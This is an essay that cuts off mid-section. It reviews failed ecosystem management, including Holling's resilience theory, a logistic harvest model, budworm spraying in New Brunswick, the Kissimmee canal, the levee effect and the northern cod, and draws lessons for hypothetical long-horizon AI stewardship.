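# What failed efforts to manage ecosystems teach about long-horizon AI stewardship

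## What it means to hold an ecosystem in a desired state

Ecosystem management is the attempt to keep a natural system, such as a fishery, a forest or a lake, in a condition that people want. A manager usually picks one measurable quantity, the target variable, and tries to hold it steady or maximize it. Examples are the catch in a fishery, the timber yield in a forest and the water level in a reservoir. In 1995 the ecologist C. S. Holling, whose work influenced most of this field, reviewed about twenty-three managed ecosystems in a passage reprinted in *Buzz Holling on target-based management* (2012). In every case, the managers had set out to control a target variable for a social purpose, typically to maintain employment and economic activity.

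Many such efforts went well for a long time and then failed. Lake Michigan's trout fishery landed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, then noticeably more for four years, but was close to extinction by the 1950s, according to Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). Peru's anchovy fishery was the largest in the world in the early 1970s. Its managers relied on sustainable-yield calculations that left out El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. When a strong El Niño arrived in 1972–73, the heavily fished stock collapsed, according to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Fishery Management*.

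Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, described a puzzling pattern in which efficient control of a target variable seemed to succeed at first but later lead to a more vulnerable ecosystem managed by a more rigid agency. He distrusted this conclusion because it implied that the only way out was for humanity to go back to being "children of nature". But if the pattern is real, meeting targets for many years is weak evidence that the next few years are safe.

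This matters for AI because some researchers now propose AI systems for parts of the same job. An AI steward is an AI system with lasting authority over the condition of an ecosystem or a society, or one whose advice is in practice decisive. The mildest version is an adviser. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) proposes less than that, treating AI as a set of research methods for sustainability science and leaving stewardship to humans. *Position* (2026), which argues for "planet-centered" AI, goes further and proposes that AI systems help people explore scenarios and reach collective judgements under deep uncertainty. But its design objective includes "shaping system trajectories toward desirable futures", and advice of that kind is hard to distinguish from steering.

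A controller acts without waiting for anyone to take its advice. In one experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), software agents choose each period's harvest from a simulated fish stock, and most of them learn to do this by trial and error. A governing authority, a role that is still hypothetical for AI, would have wider powers. Besides setting the catch, it would choose the target, decide how much risk to take with the stock, and decide who goes without in a bad year.

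### Stable states, thresholds and two kinds of resilience

Fisheries and forests are complex adaptive systems, which means their many interacting parts change their behaviour in response to one another and to attempts to manage them. Some of these changes are biological. Holling described a parasite of aphids whose fecundity and rate of development had changed dramatically in the short time since it came to Australia from Europe with its host. People also adapt. For example, a shorter fishing season gives every crew a reason to buy a faster boat. The system that responds to this year's policy may therefore differ slightly from the one a manager studied last decade.

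A stable state is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Some systems have more than one stable state under the same outside conditions, so the size of a disturbance matters a great deal. *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) explains this with a raft that has people aboard and a heavy weight on top. If the people shift a little, the raft tilts but stays upright; if they move too far, or all at once, it flips. The range of movements that does not flip it is the domain of attraction of the upright state, and the edge of that range is the threshold. If weight is slowly added on top, the raft still floats upright, so nothing looks wrong, but the range of safe movements shrinks until the raft turns over whatever the people do. If the weight hung underneath instead, the raft would sink gradually and visibly as weight was added.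 Ludwig and colleagues thought sudden failure was more dangerous because it may leave little time to prepare.

An ecosystem shows hysteresis when removing the pressure that caused a shift does not by itself reverse the shift. Cattle grazing and fire prevention let mesquite and cholla spread over much of the arid grassland of the western United States. In a 17-year experiment that Holling cited, the range scientist Glendening varied the intensity of grazing and found that, once the trees were large and dense enough to take most of the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back, and people had to clear the trees to restore it. Something similar happened in the Great Lakes. Before 1930, fleets heavily fished sturgeon throughout the lakes, herring in Lake Erie and whitefish in Lake Huron. Catches stayed high for a long time, dropped suddenly, and did not recover when the fishing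 eased. This failure to recover is surprising for herring and whitefish, though not for sturgeon, which grow slowly and mature late.

These cases are limited evidence that lakes and grasslands have several stable states. Holling called his sample "inevitably biased", noted that few systems had good long-term records, and granted that some badly disturbed ones had recovered fully, mostly where the lost species could recolonise from outside. The Great Lakes are also hard to interpret because pollution and foreign species arrived in the same decades as heavy fishing, so a fish stock may have failed to recover because the lake had become a worse habitat. Holling replied that the herring, at least, declined in the early 1920s, before the worst of the deterioration, which supports his interpretation for one species in one lake.

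The distinction that made the 1973 paper famous is between two properties that both pass, in ordinary speech, for robustness. Stability, in Holling's usage, is the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance: the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it crosses a threshold into a different state. By 1996 Holling was calling the first "engineering resilience" and the second "ecological resilience", because other ecologists had taken to using the bare word for speed of return. USGS's *Ecological resilience* (2016) still warns readers against mixing the two up. (Without an adjective, "resilience" here always has Holling's ecological sense.)

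Holling's 1973 paper illustrates the difference between stability and resilience with a ball in a bowl that has a slice cut out of one side. Stability depends on how steep the bowl is near the bottom, while resilience depends on how wide the bowl is and how far the lowest point of the cut is above the bottom. Watching the ball roll near the bottom reveals a lot about the slope there but almost nothing about the cut. Holling added that measuring the bowl would take an immense amount of knowledge, which managers would seldom have.

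Holling used the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada as his example of a system with little stability and much resilience. The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats fir and, less readily, spruce, had broken out there six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare in between. During the quiet decades, balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. When much of the fir is mature and several unusually dry years come in a row, predators can no longer hold budworm numbers down, and the insects kill the mature fir over large areas. Spruce, birch and a dense growth of young trees remain, the budworm population crashes for lack of food, and the cycle starts over. Budworm numbers fluctuate widely, yet the whole community has persisted for centuries. Holling argued that it persisted because of the fluctuations, since without the outbreaks the fir would have driven out its competitors.

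The fish of the Great Lakes were the opposite case. They live in large, fairly uniform bodies of water that buffer the weather, so their numbers had been steady and, Holling reasoned, they had little capacity to absorb a shock. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that spread through the lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal, caused the final collapse of the Lake Michigan trout. Lampreys were still very scarce at the time, but Holling followed the fisheries biologist Smith in arguing that a small increase in deaths was enough because the catch was probably already at the most the stock could bear. Fishing had also shifted the population towards younger fish, which made it more sensitive to further loss.

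"If it had not been the lamprey, it would have been something else," Holling wrote. The catch record can't show whether he was right, because a new predator can ruin even a resilient stock, and no one can observe Lake Michigan with lampreys but without fishing. The record does show that forty-odd years of fairly steady catches gave no sign of trouble.

### A fishery in one equation

It is possible to reproduce the whole puzzle, the long success and the sudden end, with one equation and one wrong number. The standard model of a harvested population is

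dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

where N is the stock of fish (in thousands of tonnes, or kilotonnes), t is time in years and H is the yearly catch. K is the carrying capacity, the stock at which an unfished population stops growing. The intrinsic growth rate r is how fast the population grows, per fish, when there are few of them and food is plentiful. The term rN(1 − N/K) is therefore the new growth each year. It is small when the stock is small, because there are few fish to breed, and small again near K, because they are crowded. In between it peaks, at a stock of K/2, where it equals rK/4.

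That peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that people can take every year indefinitely, according to a population model. If K = 1,000 kilotonnes and r = 0.4, the maximum sustainable yield is 100 kilotonnes a year, at a stock of 500 kilotonnes. Fisheries managers around the world adopted the maximum sustainable yield as a guide after the Second World War.

Suppose a cautious manager sets a fixed quota of 90, ten per cent below the maximum. The stock stops changing wherever growth equals the catch, and setting dN/dt to zero gives two such points, as the lecture note *Constant harvesting model* derives:

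N = (K/2) × (1 ± √(1 − 4H/rK))

With these numbers they are about 658 and 342 kilotonnes. Above 658, the fleet catches more than the population grows, so the stock falls back towards 658. Between 342 and 658, growth exceeds the catch and the stock rises towards 658. Below 342, the catch exceeds growth again, but here growth slows as the stock shrinks, so the population keeps falling towards zero. So 658 is a stable state and 342 is a threshold. The resilience of this fishery is the distance between them, 316 kilotonnes. If the quota stays at 90, a stock at 658 can recover from a disease or a warm year that kills less than that.

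The model also has a mild form of hysteresis. At a stock of 658 kilotonnes, the fishery can sustain a yearly quota of 90 kilotonnes indefinitely. If the stock has dropped to 200, it grows by only 64 kilotonnes a year, so cutting the quota from 90 to 70 is not enough to stop the decline. The stock in the logistic model always recovers if fishing stops before the last fish is gone. The herring and whitefish of the Great Lakes did not recover so reliably, so the equation is not a full account of what happened to them.

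Suppose the manager, like everyone else, slightly overestimates r, believing it is 0.4 when it is really 0.35. The true maximum sustainable yield is then 87.5, which is less than the quota. Growth is less than the catch at every possible stock size, so no equilibrium exists and the fishery must end.

The stock declines very slowly at first, however. Integrating the equation shows that it takes about 73 years to fall from 658 to 342 kilotonnes. Midway through that decline, the stock loses 2.5 kilotonnes a year out of 500, or half of one per cent, which would be hard to detect in a stock survey. The fall from 342 to zero takes only 11 years, and the fleet lands its full 90 kilotonnes a year almost until the end. A smaller error in estimating r allows a longer period of apparent success before the collapse. If r were really 0.30, which would be a larger error, the decline from 658 to 342 would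 take about 18 years.

Judged by the catch alone, management would look perfect for eight decades. Someone tracking the stock might have noticed a problem, because at r = 0.4 the stock should have settled at 658 and did not. Managers choose the catch as the target variable because it is what people want, but under a fixed quota it gives almost no information about the condition of the system until the fish run out.

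If the fleet takes a fixed 20 per cent of the stock instead of a fixed tonnage, the fishery survives the same mistake. The companion note *Constant effort harvesting model* gives the stable stock as K(1 − 0.2/r). If r is 0.4, the stock settles at 500 and the catch is 100, the maximum. If r is really 0.35, the stock settles near 429 and the catch is about 86, about two per cent below the maximum possible. The population dies out only if r is 0.2 or less, half of what the manager thought. The rule works because the catch shrinks with the stock, even if nobody realises that something is wrong.

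| Rule | If r = 0.4 | If r is really 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 100 | Stock 500, threshold also 500 | Collapse |
| Quota of 90 | Stock 658, threshold 342 | Collapse |
| Quota of 80 | Stock 724, threshold 276 | Stock 646, threshold 354 |
| Quota of 50 | Stock 854, threshold 146 | Stock 827, threshold 173 |
| 20% of the stock | Stock 500, no threshold | Stock 429, no threshold |

*Stocks in kilotonnes, for K = 1,000.*

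Managers also enforce the two rules differently. They enforce a quota through catch limits or bag limits, but approximate a fixed fraction by limiting effort: how many boats may fish, with what gear, and on how many days. *Harvest Models* (2020), a spreadsheet exercise for ecology students, compares the two rules and has readers make them fail. It also points to a weakness in the fixed-fraction rule. Some populations stop reproducing properly when they become sparse (the Allee effect), as schooling fish may when too few remain to overwhelm their predators. With an Allee effect, the fixed-fraction rule has a threshold too. The rule also assumes that the fleet takes a fifth of the stock, which depends on the accuracy of the stock estimate or the reliability of the link between effort and catch.

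Everything so far has assumed that each year is like the last. QuantEcon represented the effect of weather by multiplying each year's growth by a random factor that averages one, and ran 2,000 simulated fisheries under each rule for 100 years. The population collapsed in 68.5 per cent of the simulations with a quota equal to the maximum sustainable yield, but in none with a constant fishing effort aimed at the same average catch. A quota at the exact maximum is an extreme case, because its stable state and its threshold coincide, so the first bad year can start a decline. Lower quotas are safer but can still fail. In *Answers to Exercise 29* (2020), where the growth rate varies by up to half in either direction, a quota at 80 per cent of the maximum still wiped out the population "fairly often" within 50 years, and one at 40 per cent did so occasionally.

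Maximum sustainable yield can still be a useful guide, as it was for the lingcod fishery off the US Pacific coast. Fishing pressure there stayed above the level that gives the maximum yield for nearly three decades from the early 1970s, and by 1993 the stock had fallen to about 27 per cent of the size that gives that yield. In 1999 regulators declared the stock overfished and cut catches sharply under a rebuilding plan based on the maximum-yield calculation. They declared it rebuilt in 2005, ahead of schedule. QuantEcon notes that luck helped, since 1999 was also an exceptionally good year for young lingcod. Still, the managers used a target stock and a target fishing pressure, which is more like the fixed fraction than the fixed tonnage.

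In this model, Holling's two properties, speed of return and resilience, decline together as the quota rises. After a small disturbance, the unfished stock closes its gap to equilibrium at a rate of about 40 per cent a year, compared with about 28 per cent under a quota of 50 and about 13 per cent under a quota of 90. The distance to the threshold also shrinks, so a manager who timed recoveries would get some warning. Holling's evidence that the two properties need not decline together in a more complex system is the budworm forest. The equation has only one species, no age structure, and values of r and K that fishing does not change.

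### Three explanations of failure

The main explanations disagree about that last assumption. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, argued that managers who suppress a system's natural variation reduce its resilience, until a disturbance it could once absorb pushes it over a threshold. On this view, successful control itself moves the threshold, so a manager who measured everything correctly at the start could still fail to keep the system in its desired state.

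The second explanation is that managers overestimated how many fish or trees they had, and governments let people take more than even those estimates allowed. Critics say this happened with the northern cod, which Canada stopped fishing in 1992. On this explanation, the equation may be good enough, and the fault lies in the estimate of r or in the H that the government set.

The third is central simplification. This is the charge that distant planners replaced a varied system, and the local knowledge of the people who lived off it, with a uniform version they could count and administer, and that this version failed because of what they left out. Someone who holds this view would object to the idea that a single number, N, could represent a fishery.

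The choice between them matters a great deal in practice to anyone designing an AI steward. A system with much better surveys than any ministry, and no election to win, might well have saved the quota of 90 by finding out in time that r was 0.35. It would have no such advantage if its own success at holding the catch steady had been lowering r.

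## The view that suppressing variation makes ecosystems fragile

Holling and Meffe thought that successful control lowers a system's resilience because the ecosystem, the industry that depends on it and the agency in charge all change while the target variable stays where the manager wants it. They also thought that each of these changes makes the others harder to correct. Their account is persuasive in large part because every step in it is reasonable for the people who take it.

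### How success could lead to collapse

Managers facing a nuisance, such as insects eating timber or a river flooding pasture, assume that the problem is "well-bounded, clearly defined, relatively simple" (Holling and Meffe, quoted in Cox 2016, *The pathology of command and control*). They replace natural controls, which vary a lot and which nobody fully understands, with engineered ones such as insecticide or a canal. This often works, and Holling and Meffe granted that society's control over nature is "undeniably to our individual and collective benefit".

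Natural variation then shrinks. Outbreaks, floods and lean years become rarer, as people wanted, but some of those disturbances were useful. They can clear away something that is building up, as a budworm outbreak clears mature fir. Repeated disturbances also favour species that can cope with them, and Holling thought the fish of the Great Lakes were vulnerable because their waters had been so steady. Without the disturbances, the system loses resilience. Managers are unlikely to notice, because the target variable they are watching is fine.

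Meanwhile, people make investments that depend on the new stability. Cox quotes farming, pulp mills, suburbs, fishing and hunting as examples. A larger industry needs a steadier supply, so a bad year that a few small mills could have survived now puts a whole town out of work. According to Holling and Meffe, the managing agency loses sight of its original purpose, eliminates research and monitoring, and concentrates on making its control more efficient. Those cuts remove the people most likely to discover that resilience is falling.

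When problems appear, everyone involved has a reason to ask for more of the same. Holling and Meffe wrote that "with dependency comes denial", followed by demands for subsidies and further control. They thought environmentalists could also make things worse by asking only for tighter regulation and prohibition. By this stage the policy has produced lock-in, meaning that leaving it would be costly even though it is failing.

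Holling and Meffe defined the "pathology of natural resource management" as the loss of resilience that occurs when people reduce a system's range of natural variation. Because the causal claim is part of the definition, the definition is not evidence of how often the loss happens. The claim also applies only when people reduce variation in the system itself. A fixed catch quota steadies the catch without steadying the fish population, so the collapse in the one-equation fishery is not an example.

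Holling and Meffe's remedy, which they called the Golden Rule of natural resource management, is that managers should try to "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation". Following it is hard because managers must let some fires burn and some floods spread, accepting visible losses to avoid a larger one that might never come. They also have to know which kinds of variation are critical, and the rule includes no way to identify them. Holling and Meffe did not think further regulation could bring about this kind of management. They hoped for incentives that would lead to more flexible agencies, more self-reliant industries and better-informed citizens.

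### Spraying the forests of New Brunswick

Holling used the budworm forest of eastern Canada as his example of a system that persisted because it fluctuated, and he also studied what happened there when people tried to stop the fluctuations. By the early 1950s much of the fir in New Brunswick was mature, and a budworm outbreak began. The province sprayed insecticide from aircraft to keep the trees alive for its forest industry.

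Clark, Jones and Holling (1979), in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, analysed this policy with a simulation of 4.5 million hectares of the province. They divided the area into 265 blocks and, for each block, tracked the trees in 75 age classes, the new and old foliage, the budworm and the weather. They then boiled the results down to one number, R, which is the density of budworm in one year divided by the density the year before. Budworm numbers rise if R is above one and fall if it is below one. R depends on how many budworm there already are and on the state of the forest, with very different consequences for anyone who sprays:

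| State of the forest | What budworm numbers do | What spraying can do |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Fall from any level | Nothing useful, since no outbreak is possible |
| Intermediate | Stay low below a threshold, rise above it | Push numbers back below the threshold, after which predators hold them down |
| Mature and green | Rise from almost any level | Delay the outbreak for as long as the spraying continues |

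An outbreak that is left alone kills the old fir and returns the forest to the top row of the table. Spraying in New Brunswick prevented this by keeping the trees alive, but that also preserved the budworm's food supply and left the forest always on the verge of an outbreak. Clark and colleagues pointed out that this combination of a mature forest, dense foliage and a moderate number of budworm was not an equilibrium. It lasted only because aircraft kept killing insects, so it could fail if the budworm evolved resistance, a crew mixed the spray badly or a court restricted its use.

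With the province's actual harvesting and spraying rules, the simulation produced a persistent, moderate infestation in a slowly eroding forest. In the simulated early 1970s the infestation spread across the whole region, much as real surveys had recorded. The team took the biological values from independent data and adjusted only the management rules and some uncertain starting conditions, which makes the match more impressive than an ordinary curve fit. Spraying could also do lasting harm in the simulation. If insecticide killed birds or reduced their food, predators might no longer keep budworm numbers low, even in an intermediate forest. With weak predation, the simulated forest never matured, and budworm numbers rose and fell every 12 to 16 years.

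The rest of Holling and Meffe's sequence seems to fit as well. From 1970 to 1983 the province sprayed an average of 2.0 million hectares a year, more than a quarter of its land area, at a cost of about $7.7 million a year. Budworm still defoliated up to 3.6 million hectares in 1975. The people in charge had also lost track of the forest. When Clark and colleagues began their study, one of the decision makers' major goals was to reduce the stock of standing timber to a more productive level, and an early result was that the stock was already badly depleted. (That mistake would suit the explanation that blames poor measurement just as well.)

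### Royama's rival account

This argument depends on budworm numbers crashing because the trees die. If they do, saving the trees prolongs the outbreak. Royama (1984), in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana*, argued that they crash for other reasons. He reanalysed data from the Green River Project, a long-running field study in northern New Brunswick, and concluded that budworm numbers in the province had risen and fallen for two centuries in a cycle averaging about 35 years.

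Royama attributed the cycle to the death of older larvae. Parasitoids (insects whose young develop inside the budworm and kill it) are one cause of these deaths, and disease is probably another. He thought the most important was a complex of unknown causes, which he called "the fifth agent", after finding that many larvae had died without clear symptoms in the late 1950s. When budworm become scarce, their enemies gradually decline too, which allows budworm numbers to recover without help from the weather or a maturing forest. Royama thought that weather keeps distant populations in step and, by affecting how moths travel, causes smaller ups and downs around the cycle, but that it does not drive the cycle itself. He explicitly rejected the theory that the table above depends on, which is that budworm numbers have two equilibria, one low and one high.

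*Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm* (Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues, 2016) reviews the dispute and explains why the older theory lost support. A logarithmic scale, which shows changes among small numbers, reveals that budworm numbers never settle between outbreaks, though on an ordinary graph they appear to stay near zero for decades, as if something were holding them there. The older theory's two equilibria also can't explain why outbreaks come so regularly unless the weather that triggers them is equally regular, and Royama knew of no evidence that it was.

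The spraying was expensive and didn't stop the next outbreak, but if he was right, it didn't cause or prolong that outbreak either. The earlier outbreak peaked at Green River in 1949, and heavy defoliation came 26 years later, in 1975. That is at the short end of the usual 25 to 40 years between peaks. The outbreak of the 1970s and 1980s severely defoliated nearly 52 million hectares of eastern Canada, a far larger area than anyone had sprayed. Someone who holds the two-equilibrium theory could reply that moths from the sprayed forests spread the outbreak, as Clark and colleagues suspected had happened in Newfoundland, but this is much less plausible for the whole area.

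Later research has not settled the dispute. Field studies in the 1980s and 1990s confirmed that natural enemies were the main cause of the cycle. In Ontario, however, the loss of foliage also mattered because it reduced budworm numbers enough for enemies to regain control, so it remains possible that protecting foliage prolongs an outbreak. More recent work suggests that budworms in very sparse populations have trouble finding mates and escaping their enemies, and that moths arriving from elsewhere can lift a population past this point, which resembles a threshold. Pureswaran and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports parts of all the main theories and that there is no broad consensus.

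New Brunswick's history is therefore good evidence that a province can become dependent on controlling outbreaks, but much weaker evidence that this control made the forest more fragile. The second claim depends on a contested theory of why outbreaks end.

### Stopping outbreaks before they start

The older policy, foliage protection, aims only to keep valuable trees alive until an outbreak ends. In 2014 New Brunswick began testing a more ambitious early intervention strategy. The strategy is to find places where budworm are still scarce but increasing, and to spray there before the insects do visible damage. The hope, as the State of Maine's *Spruce Budworm in Maine* says of a similar programme, is that natural enemies can keep the population from erupting once spraying has reduced it.

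Early intervention suppresses natural variation across a whole province, so Holling and Meffe's argument suggests it will cause trouble. But the idea also comes from Holling's side of the budworm dispute. In 1979, Clark and colleagues wrote that policies to "knock out" the budworm in an intermediate forest deserved consideration. If Royama is right, such policies should be pointless, because budworm numbers are also rising in the surrounding forest, and moths from there would soon replace the ones killed. If early intervention works, that is evidence for Holling's theory of the budworm, but against the general lesson he and Meffe drew about control.

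*Positive Results of an Early Intervention Strategy* (2019) covers the programme's first five years. Each autumn and winter, crews collected branches at between 1,136 and 1,964 points and counted the larvae on them. The programme aimed to treat all areas with about seven or more larvae per branch, the level above which the researchers expected numbers to grow. Software scored small cells of forest by larval count and share of spruce and fir, then drew up efficient blocks for the aircraft to treat. Government staff checked these blocks. The programme treated about 425,000 hectares over the five years and cost more than $17 million. In 2018, the busiest year, it treated 199,000 hectares, a tenth of the average area treated each year in the 1970s and early 1980s.

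In 2017, larval counts fell by 60 per cent inside the treated blocks. From 2015 to 2017, counts at untreated points within three kilometres of a block rose by 75 to 105 per cent a year, and those a little further away rose even more. This comparison probably makes the spraying look more effective than it was, because the programme chose blocks with high counts. A high count from three branches is partly luck, so the next count would tend to be lower even if nobody sprayed.

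The comparison with neighbouring Québec is harder to dismiss. In 2018, surveyors found around 500 hectares of defoliation in New Brunswick and about 2.5 million in the two Québec regions across the border, which have similar forests and weather and a smaller combined area than New Brunswick. More recently, Forest Protection Limited, which does the spraying, put the total at under 5,000 hectares in New Brunswick and over 13 million in neighbouring provinces. The company has an interest in the result, but biased counting is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

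Luck also helped, because budworm numbers fell sharply in 2018 in places nobody had sprayed, for reasons the researchers did not understand. Natural Resources Canada's *Joint Evaluation and Audit of the Spruce Budworm Early Intervention Strategy* (2022) found that the programme had kept populations below outbreak levels in Atlantic Canada, but it also reported a natural crash in New Brunswick in 2019 that reduced the need for insecticide. The programme's planners had projected that the outbreak across the border in Québec would end by 2026, but in 2025 it was still growing throughout the province, according to *La tordeuse des bourgeons de l'épinette toujours en légère progression*, an August 2026 report by the radio station CIHO.

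Maine has since copied the approach. It treated about 98,000 hectares in 2025 and, according to The Maine Monitor, roughly another 28,000 in June 2026, with results due in late winter. Kanoti (2025), in *2025 Maine Spruce Budworm Update*, adds that both strategies now use products aimed at caterpillars instead of the broad-spectrum insecticides used in older programmes. The newer products are less likely to harm the birds that help to keep budworm scarce.

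So far, these results count against Holling and Meffe's predictions. They expected control to require more and more intervention, but treated blocks in New Brunswick generally did not need spraying again the next year, and Maine's second campaign was much smaller than its first. They also expected agencies to give up research and monitoring, but this programme has more than 30 scientists and counts larvae at over a thousand points a year.

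Their best reply is that it is too early to judge. Spraying that began in the 1950s also kept the forest green for about twenty years, and early intervention has existed for only twelve years, a third of a budworm cycle. The table above suggests a more specific worry. Early intervention should work in a forest of intermediate age, but a forest that never has an outbreak keeps getting older unless people cut it. If enough of it becomes mature, budworm numbers will grow from almost any starting level and no single treatment will be enough. About 85 per cent of New Brunswick's forest consists of species that budworm can damage.

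New Brunswick's programme will be tested when Québec's outbreak ends and fewer moths arrive. If the province can then stop spraying and budworm stay scarce, Holling and Meffe were wrong about this forest. If it has to spray more each decade as the trees age, they were right and the programme has only postponed the problem. The programme continues for now, and Natural Resources Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records list a third phase in 2025–26. AI may soon have a larger part in managing the same forest. Ottawa has offered up to $50 million towards a centre that would manage the province's wood supply partly with AI, according to Global News' *AI-driven project to modernize New Brunswick forestry getting $50M boost from Ottawa*. A system that measured only wood supply would have little basis for treating a forest full of healthy old fir as a risk.

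### Straightening a river

Rivers are a simpler case because nobody disputes what controls the water. The Kissimmee River once wound for 103 miles through central Florida to Lake Okeechobee and in wet seasons spread over a floodplain up to three miles wide. After severe floods in 1947, Congress authorised a flood-control scheme for the region. Between 1962 and 1971, the US Army Corps of Engineers replaced the river with a straight canal, 56 miles long and 30 feet deep, and used gates to keep the water level almost constant.

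The canal controlled floods as intended, but it also drained most of the marshes, and more than 90 per cent of the wintering waterfowl disappeared. Floridians were soon campaigning to restore the river, and in 1992 Congress agreed to restore part of it. From 1999 to 2021, engineers filled in about 22 miles of canal and returned water to about 44 miles of river, for nearly $1 billion. The canal had cost about $35 million to build, not adjusted for inflation. The engineers left both ends of the canal in place because people had come to rely on its flood protection.

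The Kissimmee is a clear example of harm from suppressing variation, and of lock-in, but it doesn't really show a hidden loss of resilience. The marshes dried up visibly because engineers took away their water, rather than looking healthy for decades and then collapsing after a small shock. Wading birds and ducks also came back in large numbers when the floods did, so there was little hysteresis, at least for birds. The Golden Rule would have been good advice there, but a simple list of what lived on the floodplain would have led to the same advice.

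The Kissimmee drains towards the Everglades, which the ecologist Lance Gunderson studied with Holling. Gunderson examined the history of the managers as closely as that of the wetland. In his account, water policy in southern Florida changed mainly after a flood or drought had shown that the existing scheme did not work, and the authorities repeatedly responded by building more works or creating new agencies. This fits the last part of Holling and Meffe's sequence. It also suggests that a crisis can be useful, because few other things loosen lock-in.

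### The levee effect

The clearest case of growing dependence is the levee, a bank that keeps a river off the land beside it. Because the levee stops small floods, people conclude that the land is safe and build on it. A flood large enough to overtop the levee then does far more damage than it would have before. The geographer Gilbert White described this pattern in the United States in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the levee effect.

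Suppose 100 houses stand on land that floods, on average, one year in ten, so an average of 10 houses flood each year. The town then builds a levee that only a once-in-a-century flood can overtop, and the average falls to one house a year. If the town grows to 1,000 houses because the land now seems safe, the average returns to 10 a year, but all 1,000 houses now flood together. Residents' experience will also mislead them about the risk. The levee raises the chance of going 30 years without a flood from about 4 per cent to about 74 per cent, so most people who take out a 30-year mortgage there will not see a flood before the loan ends.

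The levee may still have been worth building, since 900 more families have homes where they wanted to live. But it is a mistake to count the years without a flood as evidence that the town is safe. The town now has more to lose in a flood, while the river has not changed. The levee effect therefore supports Holling and Meffe's claims about dependence but not their claim about ecosystems.

In New Orleans, both kinds of change happened together. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, the federal government paid for stronger levees, and suburbs spread over drained marsh behind them. Drained marsh soil dries out, rots and sinks, so the levees helped to lower the land they protected. When they failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, water covered about 80 per cent of the city, and more than a thousand people died in the disaster. Here, control made the protected place more vulnerable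 while it seemed to be working. But engineers could have measured the sinking, and an agency that tracked the height of both the land and the levees would have had decades of warning.

On this view, an AI steward should let the systems in its care vary, even if that means allowing small floods, fires and shortages it could have prevented. The longer it holds something steady, the more suspicious it should be of that stability. It should keep checking what risks have built up in the meantime and who could no longer cope if its control failed.

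## The view that poor measurement and politics caused the collapses

In most of the fisheries that collapsed, fleets caught more fish than the population could replace, and the people in charge either did not know this or knew and allowed it. Nobody controlled the natural rise and fall of the fish the way New Brunswick controlled its budworm. On this view, ordinary overfishing is enough to explain the collapses, without a hidden loss of resilience.

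In *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (*Science*, 1993), Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued that people "inevitably" overexploit natural resources, often to the point of collapse. They gave four reasons. Wealth, or the prospect of it, brings political power, which people use to keep exploiting the resource. Scientists have no second ocean to use as a control, so they have to learn about each new fishery from scratch. The systems are too complex to work out from their parts, so people can find the best level of exploitation only by trial and error. Natural variation in populations hides the early effects of overexploitation until the damage is severe, and often irreversible.

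Ludwig and colleagues treat natural variation mainly as noise that hides overfishing, whereas Holling and Meffe thought it kept a system resilient.

The noise can prevent agreement on the cause even after a collapse. Two decades after Peru's anchovy catch collapsed from 10 million tonnes a year, scientists still disagreed about how much was due to El Niño and how much to fishing. In California, state scientists had warned early on that the sardine catch could not grow without limit and recommended an annual quota. The industry opposed it and found other scientists who would say such a species was virtually impossible to overfish.

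Ludwig and colleagues also concluded that scientific certainty would not by itself prevent people from destroying a resource. About 3,000 years ago, farmers in Sumer had to replace wheat with barley because irrigation had made their soil salty. In 1899 E. W. Hilgard pointed out that planned irrigation in California would have similar results, but people went ahead anyway. Ludwig and colleagues advised managers to act before scientists agree, to prefer reversible actions, and to rely on scientists to recognise problems but not to remedy them.

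The paper's own example of Pacific salmon shows that "inevitably" is too strong. Over the previous 30 years, managers had let more salmon reach their spawning grounds, and Alaska was landing record catches, though favourable ocean conditions probably helped. Many other stocks have recovered since. The four reasons are better read as pressures that a manager has to overcome.

### Fleets that grow in good years and don't shrink in bad ones

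The most useful idea in the paper is the ratchet effect, which Ludwig and colleagues took from the fisheries scientists Caddy and Gulland. A run of good years encourages people to invest in boats and processing plants. When fish numbers return to normal, there are too many boats, and their owners have loans to pay and crews to employ. The industry asks the government for help, and the government usually responds with subsidies meant to be temporary. The industry invests freely in good years and is under strong pressure not to disinvest in bad ones, so the fleet only grows.

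Suppose 100 boats take 20 per cent of a stock each year, which is about the right share. After several good years there are 130 boats. If each still fishes as hard as before, the fleet now takes about 26 per cent in an ordinary year, which in the one-equation fishery would lower the stock from 500 to 350 kilotonnes. If the next run of good years adds another 30 per cent to the fleet, there will be 169 boats.

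The ratchet resembles the lock-in that Holling and Meffe described, but it has a different cause. In their account, people overinvest because managers have made nature look safe. With the ratchet, good luck alone can lead people to overinvest, so it can happen in a fishery that nobody manages. It can also happen when every stock estimate is right, because the difficulty is in acting on the estimate.

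### The rise and fall of the northern cod

The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador was once among the largest in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Canada took only a small part of that year's catch. In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy listed twelve other countries that fished there in 1968, led by Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union, and put their combined catch at about 690,000 tonnes.

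At first, an international commission regulated little except the mesh size of nets, on the theory that the stock would sustain itself if enough young fish escaped. It added quotas in 1973, but set them so high that the fleets could not fill them. Fisheries scientists measure fishing intensity by a rate called fishing mortality, F. At an F of 0.2, fishing removes about 18 per cent of the catchable fish in a year, and at an F of 1.0 it removes about 63 per cent. In the mid-1970s, F for northern cod was close to 1.0. By 1978 the catch had dropped to about 140,000 tonnes.

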